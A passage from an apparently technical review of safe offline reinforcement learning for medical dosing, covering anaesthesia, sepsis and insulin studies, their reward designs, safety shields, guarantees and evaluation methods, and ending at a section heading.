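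Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, trained a policy on records of real operations to set the propofol rate during surgery. They combined CQL with a second term that favors doses an anaesthesiologist would plausibly have given. The reward scores mean arterial pressure:

| Distance from the patient's target pressure | Score |
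|---|---|
| Up to 15% | +1 |
| 15% to 30% | +0.5 |
| More than 30% | −1 |

The target is the patient's own average pressure over the whole operation. If that average is 55 mmHg, any reading from 47 to 63 therefore earns the maximum reward. The policy also receives this target as an input, although nobody could know it until the operation was over.

Another term penalizes propofol use, but the reward has no measure of whether the patient is unconscious. A policy that gave no propofol and kept the pressure steady would earn the maximum reward even if the patient were awake. The pull towards anaesthesiologists' doses discourages this. The trained policy used less propofol in total than the anaesthesiologists did, which Cai and colleagues count as an advantage, but their reward cannot show whether patients needed the extra propofol.

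In that case, imitation protects patients from a harm the reward left out, but it can also expose them to one. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compared two policies for giving fluids and vasopressors. One imitated clinicians using the patient's history, including earlier doses. The other did not see earlier doses and also used CQL. The imitator predicted clinicians' doses much better, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 compared with 0.0742.

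The researchers then raised the lactate readings in the test patients' records and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. The imitator reduced treatment by about 15%, then brought it partway back up at the highest lactate levels, while the other policy increased treatment by about 10%.

Ren and Liao attribute this response to patients near death whose doctors had switched to comfort care, since their records would show high lactate followed by falling doses. The data do not label these patients, so the study could not confirm the explanation by removing them. Changing lactate alone for 24 hours also creates combinations of readings that few real patients have. Still, the policy that best matched clinicians' doses responded to high lactate, a danger sign, in the wrong direction, and a stronger behaviour constraint would not correct that.

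### Offline Guarded Safe RL

In May 2025, Runze Yan, Xun Shen and colleagues combined both kinds of constraint in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They treated unfamiliarity as one more cost with its own limit. The method has five steps:

1. Collect the records. The researchers used 18,923 ICU stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps.
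2. Build a model of how patients respond. Given a patient's state and a dose, it finds the most similar cases in the records and uses what happened to them to predict the next state.
3. Train a classifier, called the guardian, to recognize familiar combinations of state and dose. It estimates how densely the records cover each combination and marks the sparsest ones as out of distribution.
4. Set limits on three costs, which are low oxygen saturation, low urine output and time spent in unfamiliar combinations.
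5. Run constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that tries to stay within its limits throughout training, on the simulated patients. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score.

The guardian checks states as well as doses because a series of ordinary doses can put a patient in an unusual state. Giving a litre of fluid is common, but giving one every four hours for three days may leave a patient in a state unlike any in the records. In their slides, the researchers criticise CQL for discouraging unfamiliar doses without checking the states that familiar ones lead to. In their insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found the same weakness in penalties based only on doses.

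#### What the guarantee assumes

The researchers proved that, with high probability, the trained policy meets its harm limits in real patients and earns close to the best possible reward. The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the recorded state and the dose, and that this relationship is smooth. The first assumption fails if doctors chose doses based on something the records omit. This is a serious concern because the 13 recorded features include oxygen levels, urine output and age but not blood pressure, and low blood pressure is the main reason for giving vasopressors.

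The proof also needs far more data than any hospital has. One part of the error in the estimated cost is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N\,h^{2n+m}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $n$ is the number of patient features, $m$ is the number of drugs, $h$ sets how similar two cases must be to count as neighbours, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 13 features and two drugs, the exponent is 28. The study had at most about 380,000 steps. With $h$ at 0.5 and δ at 5%, the expression equals 46, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 80 billion steps.

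Another printed bound seems too generous, because it implies that 16 records are enough to learn the familiar region with 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point. The standard inequality for such proofs would require about 23,000. The experiments also used a simpler classifier and patient model than those in the proof. The theory explains why the method is sensible, but it does not guarantee that this policy is safe.

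#### Results

| Policy | Doses that matched clinicians' | Treatment raised when oxygen or urine was low | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% |
| Patient model only | 0.004% | 2.5% | None given |
| Patient model with harm limits | 0.004% | 49.6% | None given |
| Patient model with guardian | 57.1% | 36.9% | 2.32% |
| Patient model with guardian and harm limits | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% |
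| Standard care | | | 6.32% |

The policy with harm limits and no guardian shows most clearly how offline limits fail. It reduced the time simulated patients spent with low oxygen or low urine output, but its doses almost never matched clinicians', and its vasopressor dose changed about 12 times as much as theirs from one step to the next. The patient model had no similar cases on which to base its predictions. A designer who looked only at the estimated harms would have approved the policy, even though nobody could predict what it would do to real patients.

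Adding the guardian without harm limits raised agreement with clinicians to 57.1% and reduced unsafe readings in the simulation. Adding harm limits then lowered estimated mortality from 2.32% to 1.38%. It makes sense that the guardian matters more, since an estimate of harm is useful only where the records contain comparable patients.

#### The mortality estimate

The researchers' headline result is a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.32% to 1.38%. That would save about one life for every 20 patients by changing only the doses of fluids and vasopressors. No patient received the policy's doses. To estimate mortality, the researchers started with a real patient's state, let the policy choose a dose, and used similar past cases to predict the next state. They repeated this until the simulated patient died or the simulation ended.

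The policy was trained and evaluated on the same kind of patient model. If an error in the model makes a dose look too safe, the policy will learn to favor that dose in training and then score better for it in the evaluation. For example, if clinicians gave small vasopressor doses mainly to patients with good blood pressure, the model will predict good outcomes after small doses, and it cannot correct for this without blood pressure among its features. The 1.38% shows only that the policy performs well in this model. A better test would use a model built by different people from another hospital's records, with blood pressure included.

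*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the guarded method, offers a partial check. Researchers can generate records from its simulated patients, train a policy offline on those records, and then run the policy on the simulated patients to measure the harm it causes. The benchmark reports lactate separately from the reward, so researchers can see a safety problem even when the SOFA score is good. But each individual patient model is built from one real patient's record in MIMIC-III, which is very little data for predicting responses to treatments that patient never received.

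*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* applies the idea of a guardian to another treatment, the gradual withdrawal of pumps that support a failing heart. The method penalizes unfamiliar situations instead of setting a limit on them. Its policy earned 28% more reward than other offline methods, but the evaluation again used a learned model of the circulation instead of patients.

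### Finding treatments that lead towards death

Learning which treatments to avoid may need less data than learning the best one. If a treatment nearly always precedes death in a certain kind of patient, the records can support a warning about it even if they cannot show what would have worked better. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) built a system on this idea in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does.

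The system trains two networks separately. One receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the other receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts the future, so a death three days later counts in full. The first network's ideal value, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is minus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$. The researchers proved that a policy π avoids treatments in proportion to their danger if it follows the rule

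$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If a treatment carries at least an 80% risk of death even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule cannot always select a treatment, because if only two were available and each carried an 80% risk, it would permit them at most a combined 40% of the time and nothing for the other 60%. In practice, the researchers used the networks to warn clinicians rather than to choose doses.

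Every patient either dies or recovers, so the second network's output should equal 1 minus the risk of death estimated by the first. Training them separately allows one to be checked against the other, and the system raises a red flag only if both put the risk of death for the median treatment at 25% or more. That threshold is far below the certainty that "dead-end" implies, though the researchers note that such networks tend to underestimate risk.

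The study used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, training the system on most of them and testing it on 2,942 others. Up to 48 hours before the end of the record, the system had flagged 2.7% of the patients who died and 0.2% of those who survived. If those percentages apply to the whole test group, it flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived, because survivors were much more common.

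Fatemi and colleagues also looked at 151 patients around their first flag. The estimated chance of survival began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, just as doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply. The researchers suggest that the treatments may have contributed to the decline and that better ones were available. But doctors also raise these doses because a patient is getting worse. The evidence for better treatments is that the fifth-best of 25 options had a higher estimated value than the one given. With noisy estimates, this would usually happen even if all 25 were equally good.

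Their definition of death adds to the problem because it includes the point at which staff disconnect life support or a patient asks to stop treatment. Some apparent dead-ends may therefore be decisions to stop treatment, which would distort these estimates much as comfort care may have distorted the imitator in Ren and Liao's study.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the method in two ways. They added the CQL penalty, and they judged each treatment by its worst predicted outcomes instead of the average. They used the records of 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. On the 1,237 they kept for testing, they measured how well the warnings separated patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

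| | Average outcome | Worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Without CQL | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With CQL | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone achieved most of the improvement. The new warnings also came 10 hours earlier on average. Looking at the worst outcomes probably helps because of how the networks learn. With perfect estimates, it would discard information about the sickest patients, because the only possible outcomes are survival and death. If the system averages the worst 10% of outcomes, a 5% risk of death scores −0.5, but risks of 10% and 60% both score −1.

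These scores measure how well the system predicts death, not whether avoiding a flagged treatment would prevent it, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims. Dead-end analysis assumes the best possible care after the current dose, so it may not flag a risky treatment if an ideal doctor could still rescue the patient. A limit on expected deaths is instead based on the care that the policy itself would give.

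### Asking a model for a low-cost outcome

Many newer methods, such as the constrained decision transformer, avoid estimating future harm step by step. The transformer treats each record as a sequence and labels every decision with the total reward and total harm score that followed. It learns to predict the clinician's dose from the patient's history and these two totals. In use, designers enter the totals they want, such as high reward and a low harm score, so hospitals with different limits can use the same trained model.

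If the model learns perfectly, it gives each dose with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{target}\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is clinicians' practice and the target is the requested combination of reward and cost. This can go badly wrong when outcomes depend partly on luck. In this invented example, clinicians give half their patients each rate of propofol:

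| Rate | Good sedation and no low blood pressure | Low blood pressure | Share of patients under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 2% | 46% |
| High | 70% | 30% | 54% |

Designers ask the model for good sedation and no low blood pressure. The high rate produces that result more often, so the model gives it slightly more often than clinicians did, copying the doses of patients who got that result by luck. Low blood pressure then affects 17% of patients, compared with 16% under clinicians, even though the designers asked for none.

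*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that, given enough data, a policy's actual harm score will be close to the requested one. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state almost always has the same result, which is a poor description of patients. Even in the paper's simulated tasks, some models exceeded the requested score and others were much too cautious. The researchers therefore adjust the request after training, by running the policy and cautiously searching for settings that meet the real limit. In a hospital, this would mean learning the settings from the first patients treated.

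The request also has to resemble outcomes in the records. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the gap between requested and actual results. The bound grows with $1/\alpha_F+2$, where $\alpha_F$ is the share of records with the requested combination of outcomes. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 8.5 times larger. A very strict harm limit can therefore be less reliable than a loose one, because few patients in the records had so little harm.

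Bai and colleagues give more weight to records with high reward and low cost, where cost is the separate score for harm. They also add a cost penalty whose weight adjusts during training, like a Lagrange multiplier. On DSRL, a standard benchmark of simulated robots and vehicles, their method achieved better combinations of reward and cost than earlier methods. Giving good outcomes more weight is riskier in medicine, because it may favor records of patients who were healthier to begin with.

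### Other ways to enforce a limit offline

Bai and colleagues also describe several alternatives. Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ) trains separate critics for reward and cost and makes both conservative. COptiDICE estimates how the mix of states and actions would change under a new policy, then maximizes reward under an upper bound on cost. FISOR uses the records to estimate the largest set of states in which a policy can avoid all violations, and seeks reward within that set.

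*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a contest between a policy that maximizes reward and an opponent that penalizes harm, much like the Lagrangian method. A practical version works with any offline learning algorithm and removes one source of error because it does not need a separate estimate of each policy's total harm. The records still have to show which actions cause harm. The method met strict limits on the DSRL benchmark, where researchers can run the final policy and count the violations.

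In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) tested a two-stage system on simulated sepsis patients based on MIMIC-III. They trained a policy to follow four rules from the 2021 sepsis guidelines, using a version of CPQ with a Lagrange multiplier. The policy broke the rules less often than any other method they tested, but its violation rate was still 22.88%. A filter that checks each treatment against the guidelines before use lowered the rate to 0.41%.

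The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, so most of the rule enforcement came from the filter. The policy's 78.4% survival rate predates the filter, whose changes could raise or lower it. The rules limit departures from guidelines rather than harm itself. A patient can deteriorate while every treatment follows the guidelines, and neither stage would count that as a violation.

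## Do limits learned in training hold for new patients?

A policy that meets its limit for the training patients may not meet it for new ones. Kwon and colleagues tested this by applying trained policies to simulated people with diabetes whom the policies had never treated. Seven of the eight constrained methods met the study's safety targets on the training patients, but all seven missed them on the new patients.

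### One patient for training, nine for testing

The simulator models ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 diabetes with or without one. Every five minutes, the policy may recommend extra insulin, carbohydrate, both or neither. The simulator's own safeguards block extra insulin when glucose reads below 70 mg/dL and allow at most eight doses a day, at least an hour apart.

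For each age group and type of diabetes, the researchers trained a policy on one virtual patient for five million steps, or about 48 years of simulated time. They then ran it for a week on the other nine patients in the age group. The table averages the results over all groups. Time in range means glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the standard one for glucose, and lower is better.

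| Method | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
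| Lagrangian TRPO | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

The targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. CPO's time in range dropped by 10.55 points, which means new patients spent about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. The seven working methods scored within four points of each other on new patients, so the choice of method mattered much less than whether the patient was new.

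Most of the harm came from too much insulin. New patients had more low-glucose events than high-glucose events under all seven methods and for all three types of diabetes. Among those with type 1 diabetes, CPO's rates were 12.43% for low glucose and 0.34% for high glucose.

PCPO, which after each update moves the policy back to the nearest one within the limit, failed even on its training patients. Its slightly better scores on new patients therefore don't show whether it generalizes.

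In training, the researchers limited a different quantity, their graded cost for glucose readings, to 100 per simulated day. New patients were less safe by clinical measures, but the comparison does not show how far their costs exceeded that limit.

### How much of the gap comes from training on one patient?

Limits learned in training probably won't hold for new patients who are much more sensitive to the drug. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. At a reading of 190, the policy learns to give two units, which brings the patient to 110. In a new patient whose glucose falls by 70 per unit, the same dose leads to 50, which is too low. The limit can't prevent this, because no patient in training responded that strongly.

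Kwon and colleagues chose one patient per group to represent a setting where data on each patient are scarce. But hospitals have a few days of data from each of thousands of people, not 48 years of data from one person. They did not compare these policies with ones trained on several patients, so their results don't establish how much of the gap would remain with more varied training.

Training on more patients might not be enough for these policies, because they had no memory of how a patient had responded to earlier doses. Their inputs were the current glucose, its recent trend, the insulin still active and details of meals. Training on both sensitive and resistant patients would therefore teach them a compromise dose, too high for sensitive patients and too low for resistant ones.

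The new patients may also have been harder to treat. Training a separate policy on each of them would show the best result available for that patient. The difference between that result and the transferred policy's result would be the loss in performance from moving a policy between patients.

### How the predictive shield works

A shield checks each proposed dose while the policy is in use. Kwon and colleagues added one that works without retraining the policy:

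1. Take the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly and pair each with every carbohydrate option.
2. Forecast the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair.
3. Flag any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set below 180. The clinical limits are 70 and 180, so this leaves a margin for error.
4. Make the flagged pairs much less likely to be chosen.
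5. If glucose is already below 60, skip the forecasts, block insulin and give 15 grams of carbohydrate.

The researchers switch the forecasts off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small forecast errors in that range led the shield to recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. A patient whose glucose is 78 and falling therefore depends mainly on the original policy.

The forecasts adapt to each patient. The model learns several patterns of glucose change, then finds the mixture that best fits the patient's own data:

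$$w^*=\arg\min_w\ \lVert Gw-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y$ is how the patient's glucose actually changed, $G$ holds the changes each pattern predicted, and $w$ holds the weight on each pattern. The last term discourages extreme weights.

Step 4 lowers the log-probability of a flagged pair by 5, 10 or 15, depending on the training method. Suppose a policy chooses a dangerous dose with probability 90% and a safe one with probability 10%. A penalty of 5 reduces the probability of the dangerous dose to about 6%, and a penalty of 10 reduces it to 0.04%. The check also covers only the doses the policy is most likely to choose. If the forecasts flag all of them, the penalty makes unchecked doses relatively more likely.

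#### A guarantee that depends on the forecasts

The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. If a forecast never falls below 80 and is never more than 10 too high, real glucose never falls below 70. More generally, let the threshold be $70+\varepsilon$, and suppose that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than $\varepsilon$ at any point in the two hours. Then for any dose that passes the check,

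$$\Pr(\text{lowest glucose}\ge 70)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

This covers a single decision, and a policy that decides every five minutes makes 288 a day. It also doesn't cover flagged doses that the policy happens to choose anyway.

The researchers set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the typical forecast error of 4.42 in their main accuracy test. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. The guarantee requires the largest overestimate in two hours to stay within 10. The averages also include underestimates, which are harmless here, but errors this large make it implausible that the forecasts for children with type 1 diabetes meet that requirement. Adapting the model to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

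Another option is to widen the margin when forecasts are uncertain. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* for simulated robots with unknown friction or gravity, and proved a link between forecast error and the average rate of harm.

### What the shield changed

Despite these errors, the shield improved time in range for nearly every method on new patients. Each cell below gives the change in time in range, in percentage points, followed by the change in glucose variability (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean).

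| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70, −2.56 | +13.54, −6.68 | +5.17, −2.83 |
| Lagrangian PPO | +8.05, −3.21 | +14.15, −5.50 | +4.46, +4.39 |
| RCPO | +6.90, −3.92 | +12.73, −0.75 | +0.93, +4.95 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | +5.79, −0.35 | +4.13, −0.75 | +0.67, +5.49 |
| CRPO | +7.83, −1.16 | +7.96, +0.04 | +11.80, −7.28 |
| PCPO | −0.14, −3.58 | +2.00, −0.09 | +2.92, −0.49 |

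In the best results, new patients exceeded the level that the training patients had reached without a shield. For patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, time in range under CPO rose to 95.05%. CRPO's gain of 11.80 points without a pump is less certain, because the reported spread across three training runs is exactly zero, which suggests that the results come from only one run.

Three methods made glucose more variable in patients without pumps. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue carbohydrate, which causes a sudden rise in glucose. That fits the results for Lagrangian PPO, where low-glucose events fell from 17.44% to 9.36% and high-glucose events rose from 0.29% to 1.79%. The shield barely helped PCPO because it can only select from doses that the policy already generates.

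Besides forecasting, the shield applies a fixed rule that discourages all but the two smallest insulin options when glucose is between 70 and 180. The study doesn't test this rule without the forecasts, so some of the improvement may come from smaller doses rather than better predictions.

#### Fixed rules

For comparison, the researchers built a shield with only fixed rules, modelled on safety features in insulin pumps. It forces a rescue when glucose is below 70, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active.

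These rules made the risk index worse than no shield in 23 of the 24 combinations of method and diabetes type. With Lagrangian PPO in type 1 diabetes, low-glucose events fell from 13.33% to 3.47%, but high-glucose events rose from 1.99% to 14.17%, and time in range dropped from 78.72% to 73.15%. Patients alternated between rescue carbohydrate and large correction doses.

But the fixed rules led to fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield in 21 of the 24 combinations, so they would usually be the better choice if the only limit were on low glucose. The predictive shield does better on measures that also count high glucose.

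#### When patients ignore the advice

The main tests assume patients follow every accepted recommendation. In another test, virtual patients followed only half of them, and the shield still added 3.63 points to CPO's time in range and 4.96 to Lagrangian PPO's.

However, the gains with full compliance were smaller here than in the main results. CPO gained an average of 3.47 points across the three types of diabetes, compared with about 7.8 in the main tables. The paper does not explain the difference, so the largest gains may depend on details of the test.

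### A margin based on past errors

Conformal calibration sets a margin from a model's past mistakes. For example, if 90% of earlier forecasts were no more than 15 mg/dL too high, a new forecast of 88 mg/dL gives a cautious estimate of 73. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses this idea in a safety gate for insulin.

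Every three minutes, a policy proposes a dose and a neural network forecasts glucose for the next half hour. The dose passes only if the forecast's slope and weighted average both stay above set thresholds, after allowing for error. If it fails, the program searches for the largest smaller dose that passes and gives no extra insulin if it finds none. Fixed rules then cap the insulin still active and restrict late-night doses.

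The forecast covers only half an hour, but insulin delivered under the skin has its strongest effect after about an hour, so a dose can pass the forecast check and still cause low glucose later. The program also skips this check when glucose is high and rising, as it often is after a meal. Correction doses can accumulate at such times.

Simulated adults spent 83.75% of their time in range and 8.83% below 70. This is much less time below 70 than the 21.76% under a conventional controller, but still more than twice the usual clinical maximum of 4%. Liu and colleagues also report a time in range of 87.9%, which matches the average for only the three adults whose results are reported individually. They did not test the controller without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

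They also trained the controller on two adults and tested it on a third, who spent 88.9% of the time in range and 3.8% below 70. The paper compares this with 75.1% and 24.8% for a conventional controller, but its table gives those figures for a different patient. For the third adult, the conventional controller achieved 89.25% and 9.99%. The learned controller therefore reduced low glucose in a new patient but did not increase time in range, and this patient was easy to control.

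#### Two simpler checks

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that rejects any series of doses if forecast glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, and switches to a backup controller if no series passes. Simulated adults spent 72.51% of the time in range. The 54 mg/dL threshold leaves no margin above severe low glucose, so a forecast of 55 passes even if it could easily be 10 too high. The forecast model also learns from the patient's own glucose and insulin data, which a new patient doesn't yet have.

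In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) adjust doses according to the current glucose and its trend. This avoids forecast errors, but the adjustment begins only once a problem shows in the readings, when earlier insulin may still be taking effect. Their controller had a median time in range of 87.45%, but the studies differ too much in design to compare it fairly with the others.

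### Good averages and the worst-off fifth

In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) planned doses around bad outcomes instead of average ones. Every five minutes, their program simulates many dosing plans for the next hour. It runs each plan 12 times with different errors in the sensor or pump, then scores it mainly by the worst 20% of results.

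Ten virtual patients spent an average of 77.6% of their time in range and 3.8% below 70, which meets the usual targets. The worst-off fifth (two patients) spent 11.0% of their time below 70. When 5% of sensor readings were missing, time below 70 rose to 9.2% on average and to 37.4%, or about nine hours a day, for the worst-off fifth.

These figures imply that missing readings raised the other eight patients' time below 70 only from 2.0% to about 2.2%, so nearly all of the extra harm fell on two patients. When the researchers instead added noise to the readings, average time in range did not change, but the worst-off fifth spent 30.5% of the time below 70.

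Planning for bad outcomes rather than for the average lowered time below 70 in the worst-off fifth from 18.4% to 11.0% and raised average time in range by 2.8 points. Such planning protects each patient against device errors, but it doesn't directly protect patients whose bodies respond unusually. The worst results were among adolescents, whose insulin sensitivity was about twice that of the stable patients.

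#### A safety layer that changed every dose

A separate safety layer capped each dose at 3 units and each change at 0.75 units. In the run the researchers analyzed, it altered every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.665 units. Patients received 46.2 units a day, or about 0.16 per decision, so the average correction was roughly ten times the average dose. The planner may have been proposing unrealistic doses, or the limits may have been too tight. Either way, the layer had a large effect on the results.

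These limits apply to the dose rather than to glucose, and a dose of 3 units can be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the limits for insulin sensitivity, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.8% to 3.2%, and the layer changed 72% of doses. The adjustment requires a good estimate of each patient's sensitivity before treatment begins.

They also checked whether conformal margins still worked under difficult conditions. Ranges designed to contain 90% of readings contained 90.8% in normal use and 87.2% after meals that the controller didn't know about. The drop is small, but both figures are averages, which can hide poor coverage for some patients. If the ranges contained 95% of readings for four-fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, the average would still be 90%.

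### Propofol with limits on overdose and blood pressure

Automated anaesthesia has used explicit limits without reinforcement learning. In *Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues compared three ways to limit propofol, using models of 44 patients based on clinical data. The three methods capped the infusion rate, the predicted drug concentration in the blood and brain, and the predicted fall in blood pressure (at 50%), respectively.

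| Method | How it works | Average time to anaesthesia | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference governor | Moves the target depth gradually, and only when forecasts stay within the limits | 7.1 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Safety-preserving control | Switches towards a safe infusion rate as the patient nears a point where no rate would be safe | 5.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| Model predictive control | Plans the infusion ahead within the limits | 4.3 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

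All three methods kept all 44 patients within the limits in the ordinary scenario, but slow induction is itself a problem. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues call an induction of more than 30 minutes clinically unacceptable, and say that even the longest times for the other two methods could delay securing the airway and starting surgery. With safety-preserving and predictive control, some patients' anaesthesia also became lighter again after they fell asleep, which risks awareness during the operation.

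In a harder test, one patient cleared the drug unusually slowly and was unlike the patients used to design the governor, a safety system meant to prevent overdoses. The governor had already adjusted its target to keep the drug concentration within bounds. When a surgical stimulus made the patient appear more awake, the combination led to an overdose, with infusion rates well above those of the same controller without the governor.

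The blood pressure limit also doesn't use the patient's blood pressure, because the researchers converted it into a maximum drug concentration of 4.61 micrograms per milliliter for people aged 20 to 39 and 4.13 for those aged 40 to 59. If a patient's pressure falls unusually far at a lower concentration, the limit won't prevent it. The limit also doesn't cover the 68-year-old woman on propofol. If it did, a 50% fall from her starting pressure of 84 mmHg would leave her at 42 mmHg.

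More detailed drug models may not solve this. Hosseinirad's 2025 thesis, *Automated multi-variable anesthesia*, found that the choice of model for how the body distributes and clears the drug did little to reduce the differences between patients that matter for control. The thesis instead uses a controller with built-in safety limits to choose the doses, and reinforcement learning to adjust that controller's settings.

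### What the checks need and what they miss

| Check | What it needs to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive shield | Recent glucose, insulin and carbohydrate, and upcoming meals | Unannounced meals, and patients who respond unlike the forecast |
| Conformal gate | Recent glucose, active insulin, carbohydrate estimates and past forecast errors | Low glucose after half an hour, and risky doses while glucose is high and rising |
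| Tail-risk controller | Up to 24 hours of glucose and insulin data | Meals until glucose rises, and doses that are too large for a sensitive patient |
| Propofol limits | Age, weight, height and a reading of anaesthetic depth | Unusual falls in blood pressure, and drug clearance unlike the model's |

More data about a patient can improve these forecasts, but only for the quantities already being forecast. Insulin can lower potassium to a dangerous level while glucose stays in range, and all the insulin checks would allow that dose. The propofol limits would also allow an infusion that leaves a patient delirious the next day.

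## How can harm that was never scored be detected?

An evaluation that reuses the training reward will miss any harm the reward leaves out, however many patients it covers. Researchers have to measure outcomes that the reward doesn't include. They can use old records if staff recorded the harm. To detect unrecorded harms, they have to follow patients who receive the policy's doses.

Off-policy evaluation means judging a policy from records of treatment that the policy did not choose. Most dosing studies use importance weighting, fitted Q-evaluation, or a comparison of patients' outcomes by how closely clinicians' doses matched the policy's.

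### Reweighting the patients

Importance weighting gives each patient a weight, equal to the probability that the policy would give the recorded dose divided by the probability that clinicians would. Suppose clinicians gave 80 of 100 similar patients a low rate of propofol and 20 a high rate, while the policy would choose the high rate 80% of the time. These figures are invented:

| Rate | Patients | Weight | In target sedation range | Low blood pressure |
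|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 48 | 2 |
| High | 20 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 18 | 6 |

The weights of all 100 patients add up to 100, so the estimated share in the target range under the policy is

$$\frac{48(0.25)+18(4)}{100}=84\%$$

Clinicians achieved 66%. If the reward counts only sedation, the evaluation stops here and the policy looks much better. But the same weights can be used, without new data, to estimate the rate of low blood pressure, which is (2 × 0.25 + 6 × 4)/100, or 24.5%, under the policy, compared with 8% under clinicians.

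Weighting can't reveal a harm that never occurred in the records, and when only 20 patients received the high rate, a rare reaction to it could easily be absent.

Long stays make the problem worse, because a patient's weight is the product of the weights for every decision. A patient who received the high rate at all ten decisions would have a weight of 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. One who received the low rate once and the high rate nine times would count a sixteenth as much. A few patients can then determine the whole result, as in the dexmedetomidine study, where the estimate was based on the equivalent of about three admissions. A harm that affects 10% of patients would usually be absent from a group that small.

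### Estimating the return step by step

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a critic to estimate the return from a dose if the policy makes every later decision. It goes through the records and repeatedly updates each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the patient's next state and $\pi(s')$ is the dose the policy would give there. Suppose a patient's sedation was in range after a 9:00 dose, which earned a reward of 1, and the critic currently values the policy's 10:00 dose at 1.9. With γ at 0.99, the new target for the 9:00 dose is 1 + 0.99 × 1.9, or 2.88. Once the estimates settle, researchers average them over patients' starting states.

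This method learns from every recorded step, so it depends less on a few unusual stays, but the critic's values for doses that clinicians rarely gave are guesses. Its result is also in units of the reward, so a policy that earns more reward by lowering blood pressure will get a better score. Researchers can estimate a harm they have already thought of by running the same procedure with a harm score in place of the reward, such as 1 for each hour of low blood pressure.

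### Comparing outcomes by agreement

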